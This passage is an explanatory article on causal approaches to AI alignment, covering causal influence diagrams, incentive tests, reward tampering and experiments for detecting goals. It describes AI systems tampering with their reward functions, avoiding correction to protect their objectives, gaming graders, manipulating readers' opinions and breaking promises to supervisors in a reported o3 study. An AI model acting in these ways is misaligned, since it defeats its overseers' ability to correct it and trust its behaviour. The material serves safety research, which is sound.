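# Causal approaches to AI alignment: using causal models to check what AI systems pursue

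## What do causal approaches to alignment try to achieve, and what is a causal model?

Causal approaches to AI alignment use models of cause and effect to work out what an AI system pursues and what it has reason to do. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Researchers represent the system, its training objective and its environment in a single model, then ask what would happen if some part of that model were different. Most of this research comes from the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members have mostly worked at Google DeepMind and British universities, though other groups now use the same tools.

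Causal approaches to alignment address the problem that two systems can behave alike in every test and still pursue different goals. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a conference tutorial (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), discusses an agent that learned to collect a coin in a video game. In training the coin always lay at the far end of the level, so an agent pursuing the coin and an agent pursuing the far end would make the same moves and earn the same reward. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent tended to run skilfully past it to the far end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from reward hacking because the reward was correct. In reward hacking, as *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* defines it, the designers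 specified the objective badly and the system optimises it without doing the intended task.

"Want" here means that the goal causes the behaviour, and implies nothing about feelings. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a firm and a rock. A firm sets its price to maximise profit, whereas a rock may be the optimal size for stopping the water in a pipe only by accident. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm knew it, the firm would charge a different price, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. So a claim about a goal is partly a claim about what the system would do if its actions had other consequences. A record of past behaviour can leave that open however long it is, which is why a thousand more levels with the coin at the far end would not have helped.

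### What the agenda's authors hope to do

The group set out its programme in the Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, a series of blog posts from 2023. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks.) In the opening post Everitt, Hammond and colleagues list eight questions for a theory of agency, by which they mean a theory of systems that act as if they were trying to steer the world in some direction. Three of the eight bear most directly on alignment:

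- How can people recognise agents and measure how agentic they are?
- How can people predict what an agent will do, including what its situation leads it to do and how it carries over to new conditions?
- How can people shape agents so that they are safe, fair and beneficial?

The remaining questions are what kinds of agents are possible, how agency arises and is lost, how agents relate to one another, and what people might owe them. Everitt and colleagues expect the answers to help designers choose between ways of building a system and help regulators decide what counts as sufficient evidence of safety.

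Researchers who take this approach think causality is the right language because many of the relevant concepts are already causal. To manipulate someone is to influence their beliefs or actions in a certain way. A hiring decision is unfair if an applicant's race or gender influenced it. An intention is a cause of an action. Any definition of these concepts that uses only correlations will misclassify some cases.

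Causal approaches also have a practical appeal, because people can study how incentives shape behaviour without fully understanding a system's internal workings, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues argue in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a later post in the series. Carey and colleagues propose describing a real system in a causal model, deriving from the model whether the system is safe or fair, and using the result to write a better objective. Mathematics can guarantee the derivation, but modelling the real system takes judgement. Kenton and colleagues complain that modellers often assume a model without much justification, so that any mistake in it carries over into their safety analysis.

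### Structural causal models, and three kinds of question

Causal approaches to alignment use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's interventionist notion of cause. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Causality*. Today's sprinkler influences how green tomorrow's grass is, because intervening to turn the sprinkler on would change the grass. Painting the grass green tomorrow would not affect today's sprinkler.

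A structural causal model turns this into mathematics. It has four parts:

- endogenous variables, the quantities that the model sets out to explain;
- exogenous variables, the background factors and random noise that the model takes as given;
- one function for each endogenous variable, which fixes its value from its direct causes and its noise;
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

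All the randomness comes from the exogenous variables. Given their values, the functions determine every other variable. The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example that shows most of what the formalism is for. A clinic has two treatments for a chronic disease. Let U be a patient's age, rescaled so that it is uniform between 0 and 1, let X be the treatment (0 or 1), and let Y be 1 if the patient recovers. The equations are:

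- X = 1 if U < 0.8, and otherwise X = 0
- Y = 1 if U < 0.4 − ΔX, and otherwise Y = 0

Δ is a number between 0 and 0.4. If Δ is 0.2, treatment 0 cures everyone younger than 0.4 and treatment 1 cures only those younger than 0.2, so no patient does better on treatment 1. But the doctors give treatment 0 only to the oldest fifth of their patients, whom neither treatment can help.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which Bareinboim and colleagues call seeing, doing and imagining. At the level of seeing, an analyst reads the clinic's records and compares recovery rates. Every patient on treatment 0 has U of at least 0.8, so none of them recovers. Patients on treatment 1 have U spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and the quarter of them with U below 0.2 recover. In symbols, P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0 and P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.25. Treatment 1 therefore looks better in the records, although it is the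 worse treatment.

The notation do(X=0) represents an intervention that replaces the equation for X with X = 0 and leaves every other equation and the distribution of ages unchanged. Patients of all ages now get treatment 0, and 40% of them recover, compared with 20% under do(X=1). This reverses the order seen in the records. Age affects both the doctors' choice and the patient's recovery, but the records do not include it, so it is an unobserved confounder. Collecting more records of the same kind would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that a joint probability distribution does not by itself determine the effect of an intervention, because without the graph nobody can tell which mechanism to replace.

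Imagining concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened in the same case if some variable had been different. For example, if a patient took treatment 1 and did not recover, we can ask whether that patient would have recovered with treatment 0. Calculating the answer takes three steps.

1. Use what happened to update the noise. This patient's U must lie between 0.2 and 0.8.
2. Intervene, replacing the equation for X with X = 0.
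3. Run the equations forward with the updated noise. The patient recovers if U is below 0.4, which has probability (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or one third.

A randomised trial would estimate the 40% and the 20%, but it cannot directly observe that third, because no patient goes through the same illness once on each treatment. That figure comes from the model's equations, which are needed to answer questions at the top level. Hammond and colleagues name the need for deterministic relationships, which are often hard to establish in practice, as the main drawback of structural causal models. The group accepts this drawback because its definitions of harm and intent compare what happened with what would have happened.

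Causal diagrams show common causes differently depending on the author. Bareinboim and colleagues let a single exogenous variable enter two equations, as age does here. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) require each variable to have its own independent noise, so a common cause has to appear as a node in the graph. Age would then be a node, whether or not anyone can observe it.

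### Policies and distribution shift

A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Installing a policy is also an intervention. Researchers call it a soft intervention because it replaces an equation with another equation, whereas do(X=0) replaces it with a constant. The doctors' rule in the clinic is a policy, but a poor one. Under it, 20% of patients recover. If a coin toss chose each patient's treatment instead, 30% would recover, because the doctors' rule withholds treatment 0 from every patient whom that treatment could cure.

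The same idea applies to distribution shift, the difference between the conditions in which a system trained and those in which people use it. Suppose a second clinic prescribes at random. Its records will show 40% of patients recovering on treatment 0 and 20% on treatment 1, the reverse of the first clinic's ranking. A program that learned to predict recovery from the first clinic's records will do badly at the second, although human biology is the same in both and only the equation for X has changed.

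Carey and colleagues assume that changes in the world often alter a few causal mechanisms and leave the rest intact. In the video game, the altered mechanism is the one that places the coin. The assumption is useful because it replaces the vague question of whether a system will cope with "new conditions" with a list of mechanisms that someone could change one at a time.

When a model contains an agent, the effect of a change also depends on whether the agent can respond to it. If the gardener knows in advance that the lawn now has grass that needs little water, they can choose a different watering policy. If the grass changes after the policy is fixed, the sprinkler runs as before. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues distinguish the two cases in *Agency from a causal perspective* by using a mechanised causal graph, which adds a node for the rule that determines each variable.

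### A news recommender as a causal influence diagram

A structural causal model assigns every variable a function, which leaves no variable for an agent to choose. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph in which each node is marked as a decision, a utility or a chance node. The utility nodes formally represent the agent's goal as what it maximises.

Suppose a recommender picks one news post for a reader. The post affects whether the reader clicks now. It also affects the reader's opinions, which affect what they click on later. Everitt and colleagues draw a similar system in *Agent Incentives* with one node for all clicks. This example uses separate nodes for the immediate click and later clicks to show their timing.

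| Node | Kind | What it stands for | Arrows into it, and why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Chance | What the reader thinks before seeing the post | None; the model takes them as given |
| Reader profile | Chance | The recommender's stored estimate of those opinions | From original opinions, which shaped the browsing history behind the estimate |
| Post | Decision | The post that the recommender shows | From reader profile, the only thing the recommender sees before choosing |
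| Clicks now | Utility | Whether the reader opens this post | From post and from original opinions, since a click depends on both the item and the reader |
| Influenced opinions | Chance | What the reader thinks afterwards | From post, which may persuade, and from original opinions, which mostly persist |
| Later clicks | Utility | Clicks on subsequent visits | From influenced opinions, which decide what now appeals to the reader |

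By convention, decisions are rectangles, utilities are diamonds, and chance nodes are circles or rounded boxes. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents a causal influence. An arrow into a decision node, usually called an information link and drawn as a dotted line, shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, and usually a stronger one than drawing it. There is no arrow from original opinions to post, so the recommender can respond to the reader's actual opinions only as far as the profile captures them. There is also no arrow directly from post to later clicks, which means assuming that today's post affects future clicks only by changing the reader's opinions. A reader who bookmarks the post and comes back to it next week would break that assumption, and anyone who thought this was common would have to add the arrow.

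To calculate with the diagram, a modeller supplies a function for every node except the decision, which here is the post. The agent supplies that one by selecting a policy π, a rule that picks a post for each reader profile, possibly with some randomness. An optimal policy maximises the expected sum of the utility nodes, E[clicks now + later clicks]. With a policy in place, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model, and we can use it to answer all three kinds of question: how the opinions of readers who saw a given post compare with everyone else's, what would happen to opinions if the site showed that post to all readers, and whether a particular reader would have thought differently after seeing another post.

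Counterfactuals can also be nested. For example, one can ask how many total clicks the reader would have given if they had seen the same post but held the opinions that a different post would have produced. Everitt and colleagues write this as U_{O_d}, where d is the hypothetical post, O the opinions and U the clicks. This quantity separates the effect that passes through opinions from the direct effect of the post, and their graphical criteria for what a system has reason to influence are based on it.

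The utility nodes should not be taken too literally, because after training a typical system runs with fixed parameters and receives no reward. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, concede that the agent's utility is "a kind of fiction". They adopt what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which allows us to treat a system as pursuing an objective whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. That is reasonable for predicting what a well-trained optimiser of clicks would do, but it is less helpful for checking a system's goal. In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward stops predicting behaviour, and a diagram whose utility node was copied from the reward function will not reveal this, so anyone checking a goal needs to test whether the utility node is labelled correctly.

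### From decision analysis to AI safety

Influence diagrams began as an aid for human decision-makers. According to *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information collected by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. A decision tree, which needs a branch for every combination of events, had become too large to draw. Influence diagrams required fewer probability estimates, and they turned out to help analysts, experts and policy makers talk to one another. Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (1984, reprinted in the journal *Decision Analysis* in 2005) presented the diagram as a description that computers can process and people without technical training can read.

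An arrow in these early diagrams could represent a statistical dependence that was not causal. Decision analysts used the diagrams to help people make good decisions. The diagrams became a tool for AI safety when researchers required the arrows to have Pearl's causal meaning and used them to predict what an optimising machine would do.

Two DeepMind papers from 2019 make both changes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows how to read from the graph which variables an agent would benefit from observing and which it would benefit from controlling. Its running example is a program that recommends a daily calorie intake based on a fitness tracker's step count. The companion paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks*, redraws existing safety proposals in the same notation. It compares two ways for an agent to learn what a person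 wants. In reward modelling, the person's feedback trains a separate model, which provides the reward. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person's actual preferences determine the reward, which the agent never sees and must infer from the person's actions. The proposals sound similar in prose, but their diagrams have different arrows into the reward.

Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt founded the Causal Incentives Working Group in late 2020, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, where Carey then worked. Its first four papers covered incentives, agents whose actions a user overrides, games between several agents, and agents that tamper with their own reward. In *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues noted that other research groups had begun to use causal influence diagrams, and listed a clearer account of what decision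 and utility nodes mean among the remaining tasks. *Discovering Agents* addressed this the following year by examining which experiments would justify labelling a node as a decision or a utility. According to its publication list, the group then worked on deception, intention and human control, and in 2024 on the causal knowledge that agents need. More recently, in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group of simpler agents counts as a single agent with goals of its own.

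### Three things that a causal model can describe

In this literature, "causal model" can refer to three different objects, and confusing them leads to faulty arguments about what the methods can verify.

The recommender diagram is a causal model of the agent's environment. A person draws it, and its arrows are correct if they match how readers and posts actually behave. Designers can use it to work out what would happen if the system showed a certain post, and what a system that really did maximise clicks would have reason to do. They can do this before training anything, since much of the structure follows from their own design choices. The model cannot show what a particular trained network pursues.

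A capable agent may have a world model, an internal representation of how its environment works, including what its own actions cause. This model can be accurate and still differ from the environment because the agent can't observe everything. In Bareinboim and colleagues' clinic, the doctors know each patient's age, but privacy rules might prevent an algorithm from seeing it, so an important variable would be hidden from the algorithm. The world model can also be wrong. For example, a recommender might change its readers' opinions for years without representing opinions in its model. We need a model of the agent's beliefs to ask whether it expected an effect, whether it caused the effect on purpose, and how it would act if it learned that the world had changed. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines whether agents need to have a world model.

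A neural network is itself a causal system, in which earlier activations cause later ones and finally the output. In a causal model of this system, the variables are the network's internal quantities, and an intervention overwrites one of them while the network runs. Researchers can use such a model to find which internal quantities produce a given choice, but the network's scale makes the answer hard to read. One way to make it readable is causal abstraction, a tested correspondence between a simple causal model and the network's computation.

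Evidence from inside a network can inform claims about an agent's beliefs. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that an agent built on a language model encodes a coarse map of its surroundings, with approximate cues to its own position and its goal's location. The agent's actions were broadly consistent with this map. When the model reasoned before acting, the encoded information shifted from the general layout towards what it needed for the next move. They conclude that behavioural tests need to be supplemented by examining the system's internals. However, consistency between the map and the actions is still a correlation. To show that the map drives the actions, researchers have to intervene on the map and check whether the actions change.

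*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) questions the assumptions behind both behavioural and internal methods. One problem it raises is how to distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. This is hard in the coin game, for example, because a network with an accurate map of the level, including the coin, could use the map to reach the coin or to run straight past it.

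## What does a training objective give a system reason to influence?

A designer can use a causal influence diagram to ask what an optimal agent would gain from knowing or changing. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four incentives, two concerning information and two concerning control. For each one they prove a test that uses only the arrows in the diagram, so a designer can apply it without measuring how strongly one variable affects another. The definitions cover a single decision by a single agent and assume that the agent follows an optimal policy.

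### Information that an agent could use

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could achieve higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. Suppose that half of a news site's readers prefer sport and half prefer politics, and that a post gets a click with probability 0.6 if it matches the reader's taste and 0.2 if it doesn't. (These numbers and all click rates below are invented.) A recommender that cannot observe a reader's taste gets 0.4 expected clicks per post. Observing it would raise that to 0.6, so the reader's taste has value of information.

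The test for this on a graph is to add an arrow from the variable X to the decision D, then check whether X still carries information about any utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. The check uses d-separation, a standard rule for deciding which paths in a causal graph carry information. In a chain A → B → C or a fork A ← B → C, observing B blocks the path. Where two arrows meet, as in A → B ← C, the path carries information only if B or one of its effects is observed. In the news recommender described earlier, the reader's original opinions pass the test because they now have a direct arrow to clicks, so such a recommender could gain by learning more about its readers than their profiles contain.

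A variable X has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. A policy responds to X if some intervention do(X=x) would change the decision D in some case, with the policy held fixed. The graphical test begins by deleting the arrows into D from observations that carry no useful information, which leaves a graph called the minimal reduction. X can have a response incentive if this graph contains a directed path from X to D.

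A variable can have a response incentive but no value of information, or the reverse. Everitt and colleagues imagine a university program that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and their high school. In their model, race affects which school an applicant attended, the school affects the grade, and gender doesn't affect grades. Race has a response incentive, through the path race → high school → prediction. It has no value of information, because adding race wouldn't improve the predictions of a program that already uses the school. If the university hides the school from the program, race has value of information but no response incentive.

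The response incentive is the one that matters for fairness. A policy is counterfactually unfair if changing an applicant's race would change the prediction, and the paper proves that all optimal policies are unfair in this sense if and only if there is a response incentive on race. For safety, designers may want a response incentive, for example on a shutdown button.

### Variables that an agent would gain from controlling

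A variable has *value of control* if the agent could achieve more by choosing the rule that sets the variable as well as its own policy. The test is whether a directed path leads from the variable to a utility node in the minimal reduction. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that this concept overstates what shapes behaviour. A chess program would always gain from making its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

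An *instrumental control incentive* covers only the variables that the agent's decision can influence. Its definition uses a nested counterfactual of the kind described earlier, U_{X_d}, which is the utility that would result if the agent's decision stayed the same but X took the value that another decision d would have given it. When the agent has observed *pa*, it has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy π*, some decision d gives

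E_{π*}[U_{X_d} | *pa*] ≠ E_{π*}[U | *pa*]

The test for an instrumental control incentive on X is whether a directed path leads from the decision D through X to a utility node. X can also be the utility node itself. Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest picturing two copies of the decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that has all the other effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if the first copy affects its utility.

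| Incentive on X | What the graph must contain | Where the news recommender's graph allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | With X → D added, an information-carrying path from X to a utility node downstream of D | Original opinions, reader profile |
| Response incentive | A directed path X → D in the minimal reduction | Original opinions, reader profile |
| Value of control | A directed path from X to utility in the minimal reduction | Every node except the post |
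| Instrumental control incentive | A directed path from D through X to utility | Influenced opinions, clicks now, later clicks |

### The recommender with numbers

Suppose the recommender can choose between two posts. The neutral post gets 0.5 expected clicks now and 0.5 later. The polarising post gets 0.4 now, but it changes readers' opinions, which leads to 0.8 later. Because the diagram has no direct arrow from the post to later clicks, we can calculate a total for every combination of post and opinions, including two that the recommender cannot bring about.

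| Post shown | Readers' opinions afterwards | Clicks now | Later clicks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Those the neutral post produces | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Polarising | Those the polarising post produces | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Polarising | Those the neutral post produces | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Neutral | Those the polarising post produces | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The optimal policy shows the polarising post and earns 1.2. To check for a control incentive on opinions, let d be the neutral post. If readers saw the polarising post but kept the opinions that d would have produced, the recommender would earn 0.9. This differs from 1.2, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions. The last row gives the value of control. A recommender that could set opinions directly would polarise its readers and still show them the neutral post, for a total of 1.3.

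If opinions were fixed at their neutral value, the neutral post would be the better choice, at 1.0 against 0.9. So the recommender here chooses the polarising post only because of its effect on opinions. The definition of a control incentive doesn't require that effect to change the choice. If the polarising post earned 0.7 now, it would be the better choice even with opinions fixed (1.2 against 1.0). The control incentive would still exist, because the post would earn 1.5 in total if it could change opinions and 1.2 if it couldn't.

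A control incentive can exist even when the effect on opinions reduces clicks. Suppose the polarising post earned 0.9 clicks now but annoyed readers so much that later clicks fell to 0.3. The post would still be optimal, with a total of 1.2, and fixing opinions at neutral would raise the total to 1.4. The definition counts this as a control incentive because the recommender would gain from protecting readers' opinions if it could do so separately. An instrumental control incentive therefore shows that the agent's effect on a variable matters to its utility, but not that the agent acts in order to have that effect.

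Designers can remove the incentive to influence readers' opinions by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from readers' original opinions. There is then no causal path from the influenced opinions to the reward.

### What the arrows can establish

Everitt and colleagues prove that all four tests are sound and complete. Sound means that if a graph fails a test, no choice of functions and probabilities for that graph could create the incentive. Complete means that if a graph passes, at least one choice does create it.

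The soundness proof for control incentives has two cases. If no directed path leads from D to X, changing the decision does not change X, and if none leads from X to the utility, changing X does not change the utility. In both cases U_{X_d} equals U, so the two sides of the definition cannot differ. The completeness proof constructs, for any graph with a directed path from D through X to the utility, functions that carry an effect along that path.

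Completeness means that no test using the graph alone can be more precise, but a system whose graph passes may still lack the incentive. For example, if the polarising post left opinions unchanged, it would earn 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, the neutral post would be optimal, and the recommender would have no control incentive on opinions. The modeller could still have drawn the same arrows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses diagrams only to show that an instrumental goal is absent.

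A conclusion that an incentive is absent is only as reliable as the modeller's decisions about which arrows to leave out. The tests also don't measure how strong an incentive is. In the example, they would give the same result whether the effect through opinions was 0.3 clicks or 0.0003.

### Reward tampering

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. In a paper that first appeared in 2019, Everitt and colleagues distinguish two forms. An agent can change its reward function, either by rewriting the program that computes the reward or by influencing the feedback used to train the function. It can also corrupt the function's input, as a self-driving car would if it exploited a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. An agent that exploits a badly chosen reward function without changing the function or its inputs is not tampering with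 its reward.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. At time t it receives the reward

R_t = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

where each θ is +1 or −1. By mistake, the initial settings reward rocks and penalise diamonds. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects them. The grid also has a square for each θ that flips its sign whenever the agent stands there. A standard agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. In the causal influence diagram, the designers want the agent to earn reward along the path action → state → reward, but there is a second path, action → later reward function → later reward.

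One way to remove the second path is to have the agent score predicted future states with its current reward function. At time k it maximises the sum of R(S_t; θ_k) over future states S_t, instead of R(S_t; θ_t), so later reward functions are no longer inputs to that sum. But a longer path can remain: action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward. An agent that expects its future self to obey a new reward function can still protect its current objective by preventing the change. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and gathers rocks.

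Designers can cut that path too by making the agent plan as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions. The agent then has no reason to seek or avoid correction. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, who corrects its reward function, and it then gathers diamonds. However, the agent can't prepare for a correction, because it plans as if none will come, and it won't protect its reward function against accidents.

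Another approach makes the reward depend on something the agent cannot influence. This can be the user's real preferences, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or the reward function the user would have given the agent if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. The agent then has no reason to change its actual feedback or reward function except to learn more from it. This incentive to learn is mostly welcome, though an agent might forcibly interrogate the user to learn faster. An agent that infers preferences from feedback also relies on its designers' assumptions about how people give feedback, and it cannot check those assumptions against data because it never observes the preferences.

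To address corrupted inputs, Everitt and colleagues consider computing the agent's reward from its beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The agent then gains nothing by taping pictures of diamonds over its camera, as long as it knows they are pictures. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. The agent must also plan with its current predictive model, or it could have reason to interfere with that model.

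A sufficiently capable agent might find a way around encryption or isolation of the reward process. Removing a path has an advantage over these measures because tampering that brings no reward does not become more attractive as the agent becomes more capable. But the proofs need assumptions that can fail, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other parties could inspect the reward function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. The proofs also don't show how to choose a good reward function.

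*MONA* (2025) uses the control criterion to prove that an agent trained with the paper's method has no control incentive on states or rewards after the current step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning creates such incentives on all of them.

### Christiano's objections

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held in spring 2021, thought it worthwhile to analyse real reinforcement learning systems in this way but doubted that the analysis could carry much weight. He called his thoughts half-baked, and raised three objections:

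- Most of the systems that people want to deploy will have problematic control incentives anyway, so the analysis cannot serve as a filter.
- Safety work will therefore need a much more detailed account of how agents respond to their incentives, or at least of exactly what those incentives are. Someone who had such an account might not need the general framework.
- The analysis misses important incentives. Suppose that agent A predicts the world and agent B optimises A's predictions about B's actions. The combined system has an incentive to manipulate the world, but the formalism does not easily express it.

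Ryan Carey replied point by point, accepting the facts but drawing a more favourable conclusion from them. He agreed that removing every control incentive is infeasible. He aimed instead to take particular variables, such as a shutdown button or a person's values, and either show how to remove the incentive to control them or prove that nobody can under realistic assumptions. A proof of impossibility would be a reason to put resources into other approaches. On the second objection, he agreed that researchers need more specific quantities, including the direction in which a decision pushes a variable. On the third, he said that the group had begun to study incentives to influence variables that do not themselves cause reward. Tom Everitt added in a comment on this objection that the group was developing an analysis for several agents to handle cases like A and B.

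Carey's first answer holds up well, because a designer can benefit from removing the incentive to influence the shutdown button without removing every other incentive. Later work gives mixed support to the other two. In 2023 Everitt, Fox and colleagues still listed the graphical tests' yes-or-no results as a limitation. They also described a common type of learning system that resembles Christiano's example. One component, the actor, chooses actions that another, the critic, will score highly, while the critic learns to predict the real reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the world to get more reward, but it fails the single-agent test because its utility is the critic's score. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) has since extended the evaluation and redesign of incentives to settings with several agents.

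Carey's reply addressed only part of the second objection. A more precise measure of an incentive would describe the objective better, but Christiano was mainly concerned with how agents respond to incentives, which depends on what training has produced.

### Incentives and learned goals

An incentive is a property of an objective and an environment. It is defined in terms of optimal policies, and a trained network's policy may not be optimal. A recommender that never showed a polarising post during training could not have learned that such posts get more clicks, so it might keep showing the neutral post and miss the extra 0.2 clicks. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) makes a similar point about language models. Many of them probably finish training without using some reward hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

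A system that earned the highest possible reward could still be pursuing something other than reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward does not define a trained agent's goal, because reward is a signal that reinforces whatever computations led to it. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. A high score in training doesn't show which an agent would prefer.

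The 2025 post uses a causal graph of the training process to show how different goals can earn the same score. It considers a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. An agent could earn the maximum because it wants reward for its own sake, because it wants some long-term outcome and sees high reward as the way to be deployed and gain influence, or because it has a patchwork of narrower drives that together happen to produce rewarded behaviour. If the reward is flawed, an agent with the motivation the developers intended may score lower than any of these. A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model omits how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations, and that this could be the most important cause.

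Outer alignment means choosing a suitable objective, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective. Everitt and colleagues write that their work on reward tampering focuses "solely on outer alignment".

Incentives still help to predict behaviour. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned AI Safety Gridworlds, the collection that includes the rocks-and-diamonds grid, into text tasks for language models. Even without further training, the models earned high visible reward while doing worse on a hidden measure of safety. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward widened the gap. But some of the apparently safe behaviour came from models that had misunderstood the task, so safe behaviour does not by itself show that a system lacks the incentive or has learned to resist it.

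*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides more direct evidence of the gap between incentives and learned goals. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. A model that pursues its grader's approval and a model that pursues what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

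| Version of the model | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted than the early version's did. The exact percentages call for some caution because the documents probably made honesty more salient whichever belief they taught. Both early copies broke the promise less often than the model had before reading them. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though how much more varied between evaluations. High scores brought reward throughout the run, so a diagram of the training objective would have shown a control incentive on the grader's verdict for both versions. Højmark and colleagues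 could tell the two apart only by changing what the models believed and observing how they behaved.

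## How can experiments show that a system pursues a goal, and which one?

The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is a special case of a more general test of whether a system adapts. A system pursues an outcome if a change in how its actions affect that outcome would lead it to change its policy. Good results alone don't show this, because a system can produce them by accident, like the rock in the pipe.

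### Mechanised causal graphs

In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues illustrate the test with Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. An ordinary causal graph of his garden contains the arrow sprinkler → grass. The graph would contain the same arrow if a broken timer ran the sprinkler at random, so it can't show whether anyone waters the lawn for the sake of the grass.

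A mechanised causal graph, with its extra node for each variable's rule, can show this. The sprinkler's mechanism node stands for Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's mechanism node stands for how the grass responds to water. Each mechanism node has an arrow to its own variable and can also have arrows to other mechanism nodes. If Mr Jones would water less after learning that his grass needed less, the graph has an arrow from the grass's mechanism to his watering policy. This arrow runs in the opposite direction to sprinkler → grass and shows that he waters because of what watering does. The broken timer would carry on as before, so its graph would have no such arrow.

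The test works only with changes that the agent can take into account when choosing its policy. Researchers call these pre-policy interventions and model them as interventions on mechanism nodes. A post-policy intervention acts on the ordinary variable and comes too late for the agent to adapt, so a lack of response isn't evidence that the agent is indifferent to the outcome.

To show how the distinction works in practice, Kenton and colleagues imagine an experimenter who puts an animal through the same task many times. For a mechanism intervention, the experimenter changes the task in every round, so the animal can learn about the change, and records the animal's policy once learning has settled. For an intervention on an ordinary variable, the experimenter changes only a single later round, and the animal cannot anticipate the change.

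### Finding decisions and utilities by experiment

*Discovering Agents* makes the adaptation test into a procedure for converting experimental results into a labelled influence diagram. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The utility (U) is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

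If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If an experimenter changes the ice or the usual place of the cheese, the best choice can change:

| Chance of moving as intended (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Chance of cheese after choosing right | Chance of cheese after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
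| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The procedure has four steps.

1. **Draw the arrows.** The experimenter takes two variables, uses interventions to hold all the others fixed, and varies one of the two. If the other ever changes, the experimenter draws an arrow. Doing this for every pair, mechanisms included, gives D → X and X → U, along with arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mouse's policy.
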